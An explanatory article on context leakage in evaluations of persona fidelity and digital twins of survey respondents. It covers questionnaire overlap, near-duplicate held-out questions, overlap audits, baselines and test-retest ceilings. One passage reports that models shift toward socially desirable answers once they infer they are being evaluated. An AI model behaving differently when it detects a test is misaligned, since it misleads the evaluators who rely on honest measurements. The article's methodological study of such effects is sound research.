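# Context leakage in evaluations of persona fidelity and how to detect it

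## What is a persona fidelity score, and what counts as leakage?

A persona fidelity score measures how closely a language model's answers match those of the person or character it plays. Researchers and companies now ask models to answer as survey respondents, customers, characters from novels and particular living people, and they cite high scores as evidence that the imitation works. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) defines persona fidelity more broadly, as how consistently a model's behaviour reflects the psychology and style of its target. There is no agreed way to compute the score. *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,676 papers on role-playing agents and proposed a guideline for evaluating them because the agents and tasks vary so much.

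Context leakage occurs when a model's context contains something the test was meant to draw out of the model, such as the person's own answer to the question. This can raise the score, whatever the formula, without improving the imitation. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers: the instructions, the persona description, any examples, earlier turns of the conversation and the question itself.

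### How a model gets its persona

A persona is the person or character a model answers as because of its instructions, examples or training. The shortest way to supply one is a single line of instruction. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave models personas such as "extroverted person" or "neither extroverted nor introverted person", without a life story.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares four ways of having a model write a persona's biography from records of an individual's behaviour. In the "target-aware" version, the writing model first receives a summary of the survey that the persona will later answer, with example questions. Information about the survey could clearly leak into the biography this way, although in pilot experiments the best results came from the plain version, in which the model received only the behavioural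 records.

A prompt can convey a persona through examples instead of a description. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put a few biographical examples into the context and let the model infer the character from them. For a real person, the examples may be past survey answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reproduces part of such a persona text, which goes through the whole survey question by question. One entry contains a question about where in the United States the participant lives, the five regions to choose from, and the answer "Midwest".

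Finally, developers can train a model to adopt the persona. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes fine-tuning one on questions paired with answers that show the persona, then testing it on prompts unrelated to the persona. The persona is then in the model's weights and the context may not mention it, so a search for leaks has to cover the training examples as well.

### Four kinds of test

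Shin and colleagues say that self-report questionnaires are the most widely used test of personality fidelity. They turned items such as "I have a rich vocabulary" into interview questions ("Do you have a rich vocabulary?"), let the model reply freely, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each sentence of the reply from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait. One of their fidelity scores is the share of rated sentences that fall within the persona's band, which is 3.67 to 5 for an extrovert. If a reply has eight ratable sentences and six are in the band, it scores 0.75.

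*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) started instead from 826 completed copies of a 24-item personality questionnaire. Five models each invented a person to fit each set of answers, and each invented person then took the same questionnaire. Because GPT-4o, not human participants, had filled in the original copies, agreement between the two rounds is not direct evidence about people. Each persona was also built from the same answers later used to score it, which is the purest form of questionnaire overlap.

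Role-play tests give a model a known character's profile and the dialogue so far, and the model writes the next line. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) uses two such benchmarks. In one, a trained scoring model grades each response from 1 to 5 on points such as accurate knowledge and typical behaviour. In the other, a model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) reads the character profile and a reference answer, then picks the better of two responses. The characters come from literature, television and animation, so they often appear in a model's training data.

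*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as starting from one individual's real responses and having to answer new questions as that individual would. *Who are you?* (2026) separates twins from personas that represent a whole sub-population and have invented demographics and biographies. This distinction affects what a fidelity score means. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from one participant in the European Social Survey. The answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for people of the same profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answers. An evaluator could report either figure as fidelity, but only the second is a useful measure of a twin.

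The fourth kind of test uses a user simulator, a model that plays a user so that developers can try out another system in conversation. Simulators are increasingly used as measuring instruments, as *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) points out, but their fidelity to real users is generally low, and model judges usually assess it. A leak can distort both the measured likeness of the simulated user to real users and the apparent skill of the system under test. Simulated encounters between two characters have a similar weakness. In one scenario from *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), a character wants to buy a $100 chair for $80. The seller should not be able to see the $80 target, because negotiating is a different and easier task when both sides can read each other's goals.

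### A digital-twin test from start to finish

The test in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a good one to follow because the data from every step were published. Over three survey waves, 2,058 people in the United States answered 500 questions. These covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and included a pricing study and replications of classic experiments on biased judgement. Two weeks later, a fourth wave repeated the experiments and the pricing study.

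The team then split each person's record into three files. The persona file holds everything from the first three waves except 88 held-out questions. The second file holds the person's original answers to those 88, and the third holds the repeat answers from wave four. Information can leak at this split, because holding out a question does little good if the persona file contains another that means nearly the same thing. Suchecki and Florès found that the persona detail closest in meaning to a question tends to dominate the model's answer.

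Next, software turns the persona file into plain text, and the model receives it with an instruction and the held-out questions. Mistakes in assembling this prompt matter a good deal. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* builds its "full persona" from all four waves of the same dataset, using the wave-four answer wherever a question appears twice. That is sensible for predicting how people will respond in a new study, but scoring the same persona on the original 88 questions would give the model each person's own repeat answers.

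The question can also carry a hint, through leading wording or by being recognisable as a test item. Amidei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models shifted towards socially desirable answers on personality surveys once they could infer that they were being evaluated. A question can also call up stored knowledge, which a model has from training rather than from the context. In one held-out experiment, participants saw a high or a low figure and were then asked how many African countries are in the United Nations. The figure pulled human estimates towards it, but 98.8% of the twins showed no such pull and gave the correct answer, 54, which was not in the prompt.

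The last step is the score. Software converts the model's reply into a survey code and compares it with the person's original answer. A two-way choice counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For numerical answers,

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| ÷ range of possible answers.

If the person chose 5 on a six-point scale and the twin chose 3, the accuracy is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. On average, the twins reached 71.72%. Participants who answered the same questions again reached 81.72%, a practical upper limit called the test-retest ceiling. Toubia and colleagues put the twins at about 88% of that ceiling. However, random answers score 59.17%, or 72% of the ceiling, so the twins cover only a little over half the distance from guessing to the human limit. A fixed formula like this one does at least avoid another source of leakage, which can occur when a model judge reads the persona description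 and rewards answers that echo it.

### Permitted information

Context leakage occurs when information outside the permitted set changes the fidelity score, whether the context supplies that information or prompts the model to recall it from training. Permitted information is what the model may use if the score is to support the evaluator's claim, and the evaluator has to state what it includes. The persona description is meant to reach the model, so its presence in the context is not in itself leakage, but a given sentence in it may be, depending on the claim.

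The persona file in Twin-2K-500 includes a participant's answers to three questions that measure risk aversion, and the held-out questions include a choice between two lotteries. If the claim is that a twin can predict a lottery choice from a person's known preferences, the risk answers are legitimate input, since they are the preferences the twin is meant to use. But they are a leak if the claim is that a twin can infer someone's attitude to risk from age, job and personality, because they give the model what it was supposed to infer.

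The risk answers in the context would count as leakage only if they changed the score. Every twin picked the safer lottery, while the human participants were split, so whatever effect the risk answers had, they did not lead the twins to distinguish cautious participants from bold ones. Suspicious material in the context is a reason to test for leakage, but it does not prove it.

The same rule applies to a model's stored knowledge. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models rate obscure real items, such as psyllium husk, while playing different personas. They define knowledge leakage as a model using what it knows about an item when its persona has never heard of it. A model playing an expert may use that knowledge.

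Context leakage in this sense is easy to confuse with two other problems. In computer security, the same term usually means that a model reveals its hidden instructions to a user, so information flows out of the context, and a fidelity score need not be involved. Benchmark contamination means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. That is a fault in the training rather than in what the evaluator gave the model, although a prompt can draw out the contaminated material.

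### Measuring leakage

The working measure is a subtraction:

leakage through a route = score with the route open − score with the route closed.

A leakage route is one way for information to get in, such as an overlapping question or a character's name. Leakage through a route is the difference between scores with and without information that the claim does not permit, when the model, personas, test questions and scoring method stay the same. In an invented example, twins score 0.74 with the risk answers in their files and 0.70 without them. If the claim did not permit those answers, the leakage through that route is 0.04.

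*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) gives a close formal version of this idea for another task. A model receives an ambiguous request for a database query, such as "list the top earners", and may ask a simulated user how many earners to return and what counts as earnings. The simulated user might reveal more than a real one would. The paper's diagnostic is the success rate with the actual responder minus the success rate with a perfect responder, with the policy for asking questions and the component that decides which ambiguities each question addresses held fixed. Since nobody has a perfect responder, the paper substitutes a deterministic one that returns stored clarifications. For personas, a fidelity score would replace query success, and a closed route would replace the perfect responder. The paper's datasets also record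 what the model, the simulated user and the checker may each access for each task, and a persona test could state its permitted information in the same way.

The open-minus-closed difference can be negative. When Peng and Chen hid the characters' names, the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 2.907 to 2.913 on the five-point scale, a difference of −0.006. That is far too small to mean anything by itself, but stored knowledge can make a likeness much worse, as it did when 98.8% of twins knew the number of African countries. A test with several open routes may therefore have one that raises the score and another that lowers it, and the total won't show the separate effects.

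Holding all else equal is hard in practice. Deleting a sentence from a description also shortens the prompt and may remove permitted information along with the leak, so control experiments often replace material instead of cutting it. Leakage routes can also overlap. If a character's name and a famous catchphrase both identify her, hiding only one may change nothing, and the evaluator has to hide both to see the effect.

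### When the persona really changes the model

A high score may also have a more favorable explanation, which is that permitted information has changed how the model responds in general, including on matters the context does not mention. We call this "context reconfiguration" for convenience, but it is not a standard term.

Suppose a model's entire persona description is "a roofer who grew up on a dairy farm, the eldest of five", which doesn't mention money or gambling. The model takes a sure payment over a lottery more often than it does when described as a lawyer from a large city, and it also answers differently about insurance and leaving a steady job. The job and upbringing have then changed its answers about risk, although the context didn't contain those answers.

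Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measure such a shift by asking the same question under two prompts that differ in one attribute of the persona. They then take the change in the log odds of answer A over answer B (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). If the chance of choosing the sure payment moves from 50% to 73%, the log odds rise by about 1. A large shift is not necessarily faithful, since in their comparison with human surveys, choosing the version of a model that reacted more strongly to personas could make the fit to people worse.

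A model's statements about its own identity are weak evidence for or against persona fidelity. Berczi and colleagues used several methods to turn OpenAI's GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and each version introduced itself as him in much the same words. A fidelity test that only asked for a name would have scored them alike. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples in the context refused, while the version with a short written instruction gave advice in character.

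### The leakage routes

Each of these counts as a leak only where the information lies outside the permitted set.

| Route | What gets in |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire overlap | The persona description contains answers to the test questionnaire, or its wording |
| Description written for the test | The writer of the biography saw the test questions or their topics |
| Similar questions | The persona data include the person's answers to questions close in meaning to the held-out ones |
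| Famous name | A name calls up what the model learned about that person or character in training |
| Stored knowledge | The question calls up facts that the persona could not have known |
| Another party's secrets | The simulated person can see someone else's private goals, or the correct solution |
| Leading question | The wording suggests which answer would fit the persona |
| Recognisable test | The format reveals that an evaluation is under way and what a good answer looks like |
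| Earlier conversation | Previous turns contain the answer or a strong hint of it |
| Judge with the description | The model judge reads the persona text and rewards answers that repeat it |

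## Does the persona description contain the answers to the questionnaire?

It often does. Researchers commonly write a persona description from someone's questionnaire answers, or from the trait words that the questionnaire measures, and then test the persona with the same questionnaire or a closely related one. A high score may then mean only that the model found the answers in its context.

In an invented example, a woman agrees with the questionnaire item "I find it hard to say no to people", and her persona description then says "Marta rarely turns down a request, even when her week is already full." When the test repeats the item, the model answers "agree" and its fidelity score goes up. The model can get this answer from that one sentence, without inferring anything else about Marta's character. It would need a broader inference to predict whether she haggles over the price of a used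 car, which the description doesn't mention.

The evaluation is even more circular when the persona description consists of test items. *The Power of Personality* (2025) gives an agent low in neuroticism (the tendency to worry and get upset) phrases from a personality scale, such as "Rarely get irritated" and "Seldom feel blue". *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reprints a version of the Big Five Inventory, a common 44-item questionnaire, that includes the statement "I see myself as someone who is depressed, blue". A model with "Seldom feel blue" in its prompt would need to infer little to answer that item.

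The persona description may contain the answers to the questionnaire if the evaluator claims only that a model can recover them from the description, but not if the evaluator claims that the model responds as a person fitting that description would.

### The same questionnaire, before and after

Amidei and colleagues built their personas from an abbreviated Eysenck Personality Questionnaire and then tested them with the same questionnaire. It has six yes-or-no questions on each of four scales: extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (roughly, hostility and disregard for rules) and a "lie" scale, which identifies people who present themselves as implausibly virtuous. In the prompt, they told the models that wrote the biographies not to include or refer to the original questions.

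In the published examples, the models paraphrased many of the questions in the persona descriptions. One persona "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", which closely follows the question "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?" Another is "always practicing what they preach", which follows "Do you always practice what you preach?"

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a biography of a marketing manager called Emily that miscopied some of the source respondent's questionnaire answers, which makes it useful for detecting leakage. The respondent had answered "no" to three questions: whether they could liven up a dull party, whether they often felt lonely, and whether it is better to follow society's rules than to go your own way. But the biography gave Emily a talent for livening up dull parties, occasional loneliness and a belief in following society's rules. On the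 retest, her extraversion rose from 0 to 1, her neuroticism rose from 1 to 2 and her psychoticism fell from 2 to 1. These are exactly the changes to expect if the model took its answers from the biography, although Emily is only one persona out of thousands.

Across all the personas, the retest scores stayed close to the originals. The error in the table is the average distance between the original and retest scores, on a scale from 0 to 6. The last two columns give the correlation between the personas' Eysenck scores and their scores for the same trait on the Big Five Inventory, which they also took.

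| Model that wrote and played the personas | Error, extraversion | Error, neuroticism | Cross-test correlation, extraversion | Cross-test correlation, neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 | 1.29 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

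GPT-4o reproduced 97.7% of the individual extraversion answers and 93.0% of the neuroticism answers. It also reproduced 99.2% of the lie-scale answers, but a persona that always gave the virtuous answer would have matched about 98% of them, because the source respondents averaged 5.89 out of 6 on that scale.

The team also altered the source answers to give every respondent the highest possible psychoticism score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's personas then averaged 5.51 on the retest, up from 0.61, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose only from 1.38 to 2.75. The source answers clearly affect the personas' answers, but this would happen whether the model was copying or playing a convincing character.

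### Does a second questionnaire escape the overlap?

Amidei and colleagues noticed that the biographies closely followed the Eysenck questions, and used the Big Five Inventory to check whether that explained the results. They took the high correlations between the two questionnaires as a sign that the models had embedded the traits more deeply.

Treating the correlation between the model's Big Five and Eysenck results as evidence of persona fidelity seems too generous. The first item of the Big Five Inventory is "Is talkative", and the second Eysenck question is "Are you a talkative person?", so a biography that shows whether someone is talkative answers both. The model also answered both questionnaires from the same biography, so the correlation compares two sets of the model's answers and includes none from the original respondent.

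Extraversion was also unusually easy because the second questionnaire only had to separate high scorers from low scorers. The source scores averaged 2.26 with a standard deviation of 2.79, close to the maximum of about 2.91 possible with that average, so nearly all respondents must have scored at or near 0 or 6.

The Big Five Inventory is more informative about what the Eysenck questions don't cover. On openness, the source respondents averaged 4.50 out of 5, but the personas averaged between 3.19 and 4.02, depending on the model. Psychoticism should correlate negatively with agreeableness, but the correlation was close to zero for four models and +0.44 for Llama 3.2 3B. Amidei and colleagues suggest that the psychoticism scale's known unreliability may be the cause. The standard deviation of extraversion scores also more than doubled, from 0.71 among the source respondents to 1.49 among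 GPT-4o's personas. Perhaps the yes-or-no answers made moderately outgoing people look extreme.

The second questionnaire avoids the overlap for openness but not for extraversion or neuroticism, and all the high correlations are for those two traits. It would be better to compare each persona's Big Five answers with those of its own source respondent.

### Life stories from 290 real profiles

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) puts a much longer text between the questionnaire and the test, and it uses real people. The 290 participants had completed the HEXACO-60, a 60-item questionnaire that measures honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They also completed nine other scales on trust, social anxiety and psychopathic traits.

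Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 received a participant's answers to all 60 items, the six trait averages and the nine other scores. It also received biographical facts from transcripts of the participant's conversations and a short description of their appearance. It used these to write a prompt of about 1,000 words, addressed to "you", that covered every trait and gave examples of behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-part life-story interview of about 8,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only this interview, then filled in the 60 items on the person's behalf.

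The resulting trait scores correlated with the participants' own at r = 0.750 on average, from 0.682 for conscientiousness to 0.825 for extraversion. Wigler and colleagues use a separate study as a ceiling, in which people took a longer version of the questionnaire twice, 13 days apart, and their two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.887. The average for the stories was about 85% of this human test-retest reliability. Other models gave similar results, with averages from 0.64 to 0.74 across ten story writers. The human figure of 0.887 also makes GPT-4o's correlation of 0.99 between two different extraversion questionnaires look suspiciously high.

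When Sonnet scored the 1,000-word prompt instead of the story, the correlation was 0.882. The prompt contained about as much information on the participant's trait scores as a second attempt at the questionnaire would, and the story lost only some of it. Studies that infer personality from what real people write or say get correlations of roughly 0.37 to 0.53. Wigler and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because their stories come from prompts full of personality information. The warning is fair, and the gap also shows how much easier it is to infer personality from text based on a questionnaire.

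### What the leakage checks rule out

To look for copied items, Wigler and colleagues compared every sentence in the stories with every questionnaire item, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

word overlap = distinct words that appear in both sentences ÷ distinct words that appear in either.

In about 2.3 million words of stories, no sentence scored above 0.7. But each story contained an average of 7.9 self-descriptions that overlapped in theme with a questionnaire item.

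The other main check was masked matching. Google's Gemini 3 Flash removed all biographical details from the prompts and left only the personality descriptions. For each story, a model then had to pick the right description out of five, so chance accuracy was 20%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 79.4% right and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast got 79.0%. Gemini got 95.2%, but Wigler and colleagues set this result aside because Gemini had also done the masking.

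These checks show that the stories did not reproduce the questionnaire word for word, and that a name, job or home town alone could not explain how well they were matched. Memorisation is also unlikely, since OLMo, an open model that had no access to the participants' data in training, still recovered the scores at 0.611.

However, the checks can't rule out that the answers were passed along in paraphrase from one step to the next. Suppose a participant strongly agreed with Marta's item. Opus could write that she finds it almost impossible to refuse a favour, GPT-4.1 could turn that into a scene in which she spends her birthday helping a colleague move house, and Sonnet could read the scene and choose "strongly agree". The word-overlap check would miss this, and it covered the stories, not the prompts, which is where the item answers came in. Masked matching would miss it too, because removing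 the biography leaves the personality sentences in place, and Opus wrote those with all 60 answers available. A story that only acted out the questionnaire would score very well on masked matching.

Opus received only summary scores for the nine other scales, and the average correlation there was about 0.52, against 0.750 for the six traits with item answers. This gap hints at how much the item answers matter, but it doesn't measure the leak, because trust and psychopathic traits may be harder to show in a life story. A direct test would give Opus only 30 of the 60 answers and compare how well Sonnet recovers those with how well it recovers the other 30.

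The experiment is good evidence that a personality profile can be preserved when it is turned into a long story, and using the 60 answers is acceptable for testing that claim. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the model can predict how such a person would behave in situations the profile doesn't cover.

### The comparison with real conversations

Wigler and colleagues' best reply to this criticism is a comparison with how the participants really talked. For 248 people with at least three recorded conversations, models rated the stories and the conversations on ten features, such as warmth, vulnerability and humour. The two sets of ratings correlated positively on all ten features, with an average correlation of 0.184 and a high of 0.268 for vulnerability. Wigler and colleagues count nine of the ten correlations as significant, but only five of the p-values they list are below their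 threshold of 0.005.

An average correlation of 0.184 means the stories account for about 3% of the differences between people in conversation. The true link may be stronger, because the conversations lasted only three minutes and the models that rated them agreed only moderately. Participants with higher emotionality scores had stories whose mood varied more from section to section (r = 0.303), and their own mood varied more from one real conversation to another (r = 0.170). Such a pattern of behaviour over time is harder to explain as a copied answer, although the prompts did describe each person's emotional patterns.

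The comparison has two problems. Opus had received facts from the participants' conversations, so some of the similarity may have come from those facts. Personality questionnaires also weakly predict how people behave, so a story that only illustrated the questionnaire answers would correlate with real conversations too. The useful baseline would be how well the raw questionnaire scores predict the same ten features. If the stories predicted those features no better than the scores did, the models would have passed on the questionnaire's information without adding to it.

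### Overlap audits and how they fail

An overlap audit compares the persona description with the test items to see whether it already contains the answers. The easiest method is to count shared words, but it misses paraphrases. Marta's sentence shares no words with her item, so the overlap is 0 even though the sentence determines the answer. "You find it hard to say no" is nearly a copy of its item, but it scores 6/9, or 0.67, and would go unflagged at a threshold of 0.7. Long sentences escape detection more easily because each extra word lowers the score. The Eysenck paraphrase about staying in the background, which Amidei and colleagues singled out as an echo, scores 0.25.

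Sentence embeddings do better with paraphrases. A model converts each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and the audit flags the closest pairs of description sentences and questionnaire items. But it also flags sentences that only share a topic with an item. For example, it may match "Marta met her husband at a party" with an item about parties, even though the sentence doesn't give away the answer. It can also miss an answer that follows from several sentences together if none of them resembles the item.

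In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed a model's personality by altering its internal activity. They recorded this activity under prompts that encourage a trait and prompts that suppress it, then added the difference back while the model was writing. They also used embeddings to compare the 400 questions from this procedure with the 800 dialogue scenarios in their benchmark, and found an average similarity of 0.08 on BERTScore.

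Feng and colleagues report a maximum similarity of 0.21 across the 320,000 pairs, below the 0.5 to 0.6 they cite as the usual threshold for similar meaning, so by this measure there are no near-duplicates. The average alone could not show this, because it would rise only to about 0.082 even if every one of the 800 scenarios had an exact duplicate among the questions. Scoring a few deliberate paraphrases would have made the result even more convincing by showing what value a real duplicate gets.

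The audit did not cover the Big Five Inventory, which Feng and colleagues used for another part of their testing. Their definition of the "outgoing" trait includes "talkative" and "assertive", and both words appear in the inventory's items. They turned the items into scenarios before the test, which probably reduced the overlap in wording, but the scenarios still measure much the same things the definition describes.

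Evaluators can also give a separate model only the description and have it fill in the questionnaire. Sonnet's 0.882 on the prompts of Wigler and colleagues is in effect the result of such an audit. The audit catches answers that are paraphrased or that emerge from combining sentences, but it doesn't separate answers that the description states from those that a good reader can infer, and a biography is meant to allow such inferences. Making the auditing model quote the sentence that settles each answer partly solves this problem. The audit also needs a run with no description, because models have strong default answers. Without a persona, GPT-4.1 rated itself 5.0 out of 5 for both honesty-humility and conscientiousness, which will match some people by chance.

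### Changing the test

Every audit misses something, so researchers can also change the test. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had each persona describe itself on an 18-item questionnaire, then tested its behaviour with 30 fixed-choice situations and 18 open questions, the latter scored by a model judge. For 75 public figures and fictional characters, self-description and behaviour correlated at 0.92 when the prompt stated the persona's traits, but 0.74 when it contained only dialogue.

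Stating the traits may not make a persona that much more faithful. The trait words can separately determine the questionnaire answers and the choices in the situations, and the two will then agree because they have the same source. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the version with stated traits as an upper reference point. They found the same ranking of prompts when they compared the personas with trait ratings from an online community, but the stated traits came from those ratings, so that version's first place in the ranking was circular.

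Another approach is to keep the questionnaire but remove the words that reveal the trait. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) did this with a 40-item questionnaire on personal values, and the models' answers became less consistent across items meant to measure the same thing. Demographic personas also shifted answers to the ordinary questionnaire in the expected directions, but had no such orderly effect on how likely the models were to generate particular text. Both results suggest that a model can infer from an item's wording which answer fits the persona.

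*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) used one questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, and varied the answer format between numbers, phrases and letters, a smaller change than the title suggests. Fine-tuning five small or old models on about 2,100 personal essays whose writers had Big Five labels reduced the variance of the answers by about 15% to 33%. For GPT-3.5, it also brought the results from the three formats closer together. However, the variance is taken over 32 target personalities, so part of the drop could mean that the models had become worse at telling these apart.

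The 32 personalities are all the combinations of high and low on five traits. No model reproduced more than three of them in full, even though the test prompt named the target traits in phrases such as "positive in openness". Guessing would get one on average. Trait words in the context evidently don't guarantee a good score, at least with these models. Rajput and colleagues also put half of the questionnaire into the training prompts, with answers to suit each target personality, and tested on the other half. The effect was inconsistent, with GPT-3.5 going from one correct profile to two and Llama 3.1 8B going from two to one.

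When Amidei and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, biographies based on questionnaire answers, it reproduced 91% of those answers for extraversion and 81% for neuroticism. The two results are only roughly comparable, because getting all five traits right is a much stricter test. Still, a model that got each trait right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would match about ten of the 32 profiles, and GPT-3.5 matched only one or two. The most likely reason for the difference is that the biographies contained answers to individual questions, while the model had to infer those answers from the trait labels.

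## How much of a digital twin's accuracy comes from similar questions it has already seen answered?

Evaluators usually take more care with digital twins than with personas written from a questionnaire. They remove each test question from the person's data before giving the rest to the model. But surveys tend to include several questions on the same topic, so removing only the exact question leaves similar questions and the person's answers to them in the prompt.

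The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, asks whether sex before marriage is always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. A follow-up asks the same about people aged 14 to 16. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) used people's survey answers to predict their answer to the first question, but left their answer to the second in the prompt. Someone who finds nothing wrong with sex at 14 is unlikely to object to it between adults, so that answer nearly determines the other. Answering "always wrong" to the follow-up is much less informative, because many people who accept premarital sex between adults think it is always wrong for teenagers.

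### How researchers build and test a twin

Later work on twins largely builds on the method of Park and colleagues. They recruited 1,052 US adults, who each talked with an AI voice interviewer for about two hours about their life story, work, health, politics and other topics. The participants then took the General Social Survey, the Big Five Inventory, five economic games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

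Each twin is a prompt containing the person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, followed by up to four survey questions and an instruction to predict how the person answered them. For the General Social Survey, the score is the percentage of predictions that exactly match the person's answers. The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and a 2026 revision reran the predictions with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The figures below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

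When a twin is built from an interview, the interviewer may have already asked some of the survey questions used to test it. To find these, GPT-4.1 compared all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, people checked the results, and the team dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions from the test. One was "Were you born in this country (U.S.)?", which the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words. The interview twins matched 72.4% of answers with the 27 questions included and 69.4% without them, so they must have got about 89% of the dropped questions right.

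For twins built from survey answers, the team removed only the questions the model was answering. A search for synonymous pairs within the survey found none, and it didn't flag the two questions about premarital sex because they ask different things. The team used a stricter rule for the personality inventory. For example, it withheld every extraversion item when predicting someone's extraversion.

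### The most common answer as a baseline

A score of 69.4% is hard to interpret without knowing what a model would score with no information about the person. Uniform random guessing, which picks every option equally often, is far too easy to beat to be a useful baseline. If 80 out of 100 people answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, random guessing matches about 50 of them, while a program that always answers "yes" matches 80. A twin that matches 78 beats random guessing but does worse than a program that ignores the individual. When the score depends on the distance between the predicted and actual answers, the equivalent baseline is to give everyone the median answer.

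The difference is large on the 150 questions that Park and colleagues kept. The last column of the table gives the share of the distance from baseline to retest:

share = (score − most common answer) ÷ (retest − most common answer).

| Source of the prediction | Exact matches | Gain over most common answer | Share of distance to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | −24.3 points | none |
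| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Twin from a self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.4 points | 2% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 1.1 points | 5% |
| Twin from other survey answers | 69.3% | 10.0 points | 50% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% | 10.1 points | 50% |
| Twin from both | 72.8% | 13.5 points | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 20.2 points | 100% |

The demographic twins are much more accurate than random guessing, but barely more accurate than a program that gives everyone the same answer.

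The common-answer baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the participants' own answers to find the most common one, and nobody has those answers before running the survey. Taking the most common answers from the public 2022 survey instead gives 56.3% on the 132 questions available for that comparison. Where no human data exist, evaluators can use an "empty persona", asking the same model the same question with no personal information. This measures the model's default answer, which may not be the popular one.

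### The test-retest ceiling

Researchers often express a twin's score as a share of the test-retest ceiling. According to Toubia and colleagues, the first version of the interview study reported twins that were 85% as accurate as people's own second answers. Always giving the most common answer would score about 75% on the same scale, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds.

A very good twin could exceed this ceiling. Suppose a woman would answer "yes" to a question 80% of the time. Her answers on two occasions would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always answers "yes" would be right 80% of the time.

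A subtler leak can occur when a twin's data and the test answers come from the same sitting. A passing mood, or a habit of choosing the middle option that day, would affect both, and the model could pick up on it without learning anything lasting about the person. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against the second round of answers, given two weeks later, the demographic twins lost 0.1 points, the interview twins lost 0.9 and the survey twins lost 1.6. The survey twins' data came from the same sitting as the original test answers, which probably explains why they lost the most, although nobody has tested this directly.

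### Splitting the score by nearness

A single score doesn't show how much of a twin's success depends on questions in the prompt that closely resemble the test questions. In this invented example, a quarter of the test questions have a near-duplicate in the prompt.

| Test questions | Share of test | Twin | Most common answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a near-duplicate in the prompt | 25% | 96% | 57% | 39 points |
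| New | 75% | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| All | 100% | 69% | 57% | 12 points |

On new questions, the twin gains only 3 points from knowing the person, compared with an apparent gain of 12 points across the whole test. The quarter of questions with near-duplicates, on which it gains 39 points, contribute 9.75 of those 12. The score also depends on how the evaluator put the test together, and the same twin would score 78% if half the questions had near-duplicates.

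To make such a split, the evaluator has to decide which questions count as near. Similar wording is a poor guide, as it is in an overlap audit of a questionnaire. A person's party strongly predicts their view of gun permits, although the two questions share hardly any words. A statistical measure works better, such as how well other people's answers to one question predict their answers to the other.

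Park and colleagues trained a model that shows how strong these statistical links are. It used gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of if-then rules, to learn how other participants' demographics and survey answers go together. It scored 72.6% on new people, almost exactly the same as the Opus 5.5 twins that had both the survey and the interview. The remaining survey answers are therefore enough to reach that score without any understanding of language or personality. The comparison is slightly unfair to the twins, which had no access to other people's answers to the test questions.

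The baseline and the ceiling also need to be split between near questions and the rest, because near questions are often factual ones that people answer consistently, and a twin may do well on them for that reason. The 27 dropped questions were mostly about topics such as education, marriage and birthplace, so the 89% can't be attributed entirely to overlap. Proving that the related answer caused the higher score takes an experiment, such as a planted leak or a mismatched persona, because a split leaves the prompt unchanged.

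### What the interviews gave away

An analysis of 200 participants by Park and colleagues is the closest thing to a nearness split on real data. Opus 5.5 processed each transcript and labeled the person's answer to each of the 150 questions as stated, implied or neither. One participant had said "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which implies an answer to the question about having a supervisor at work.

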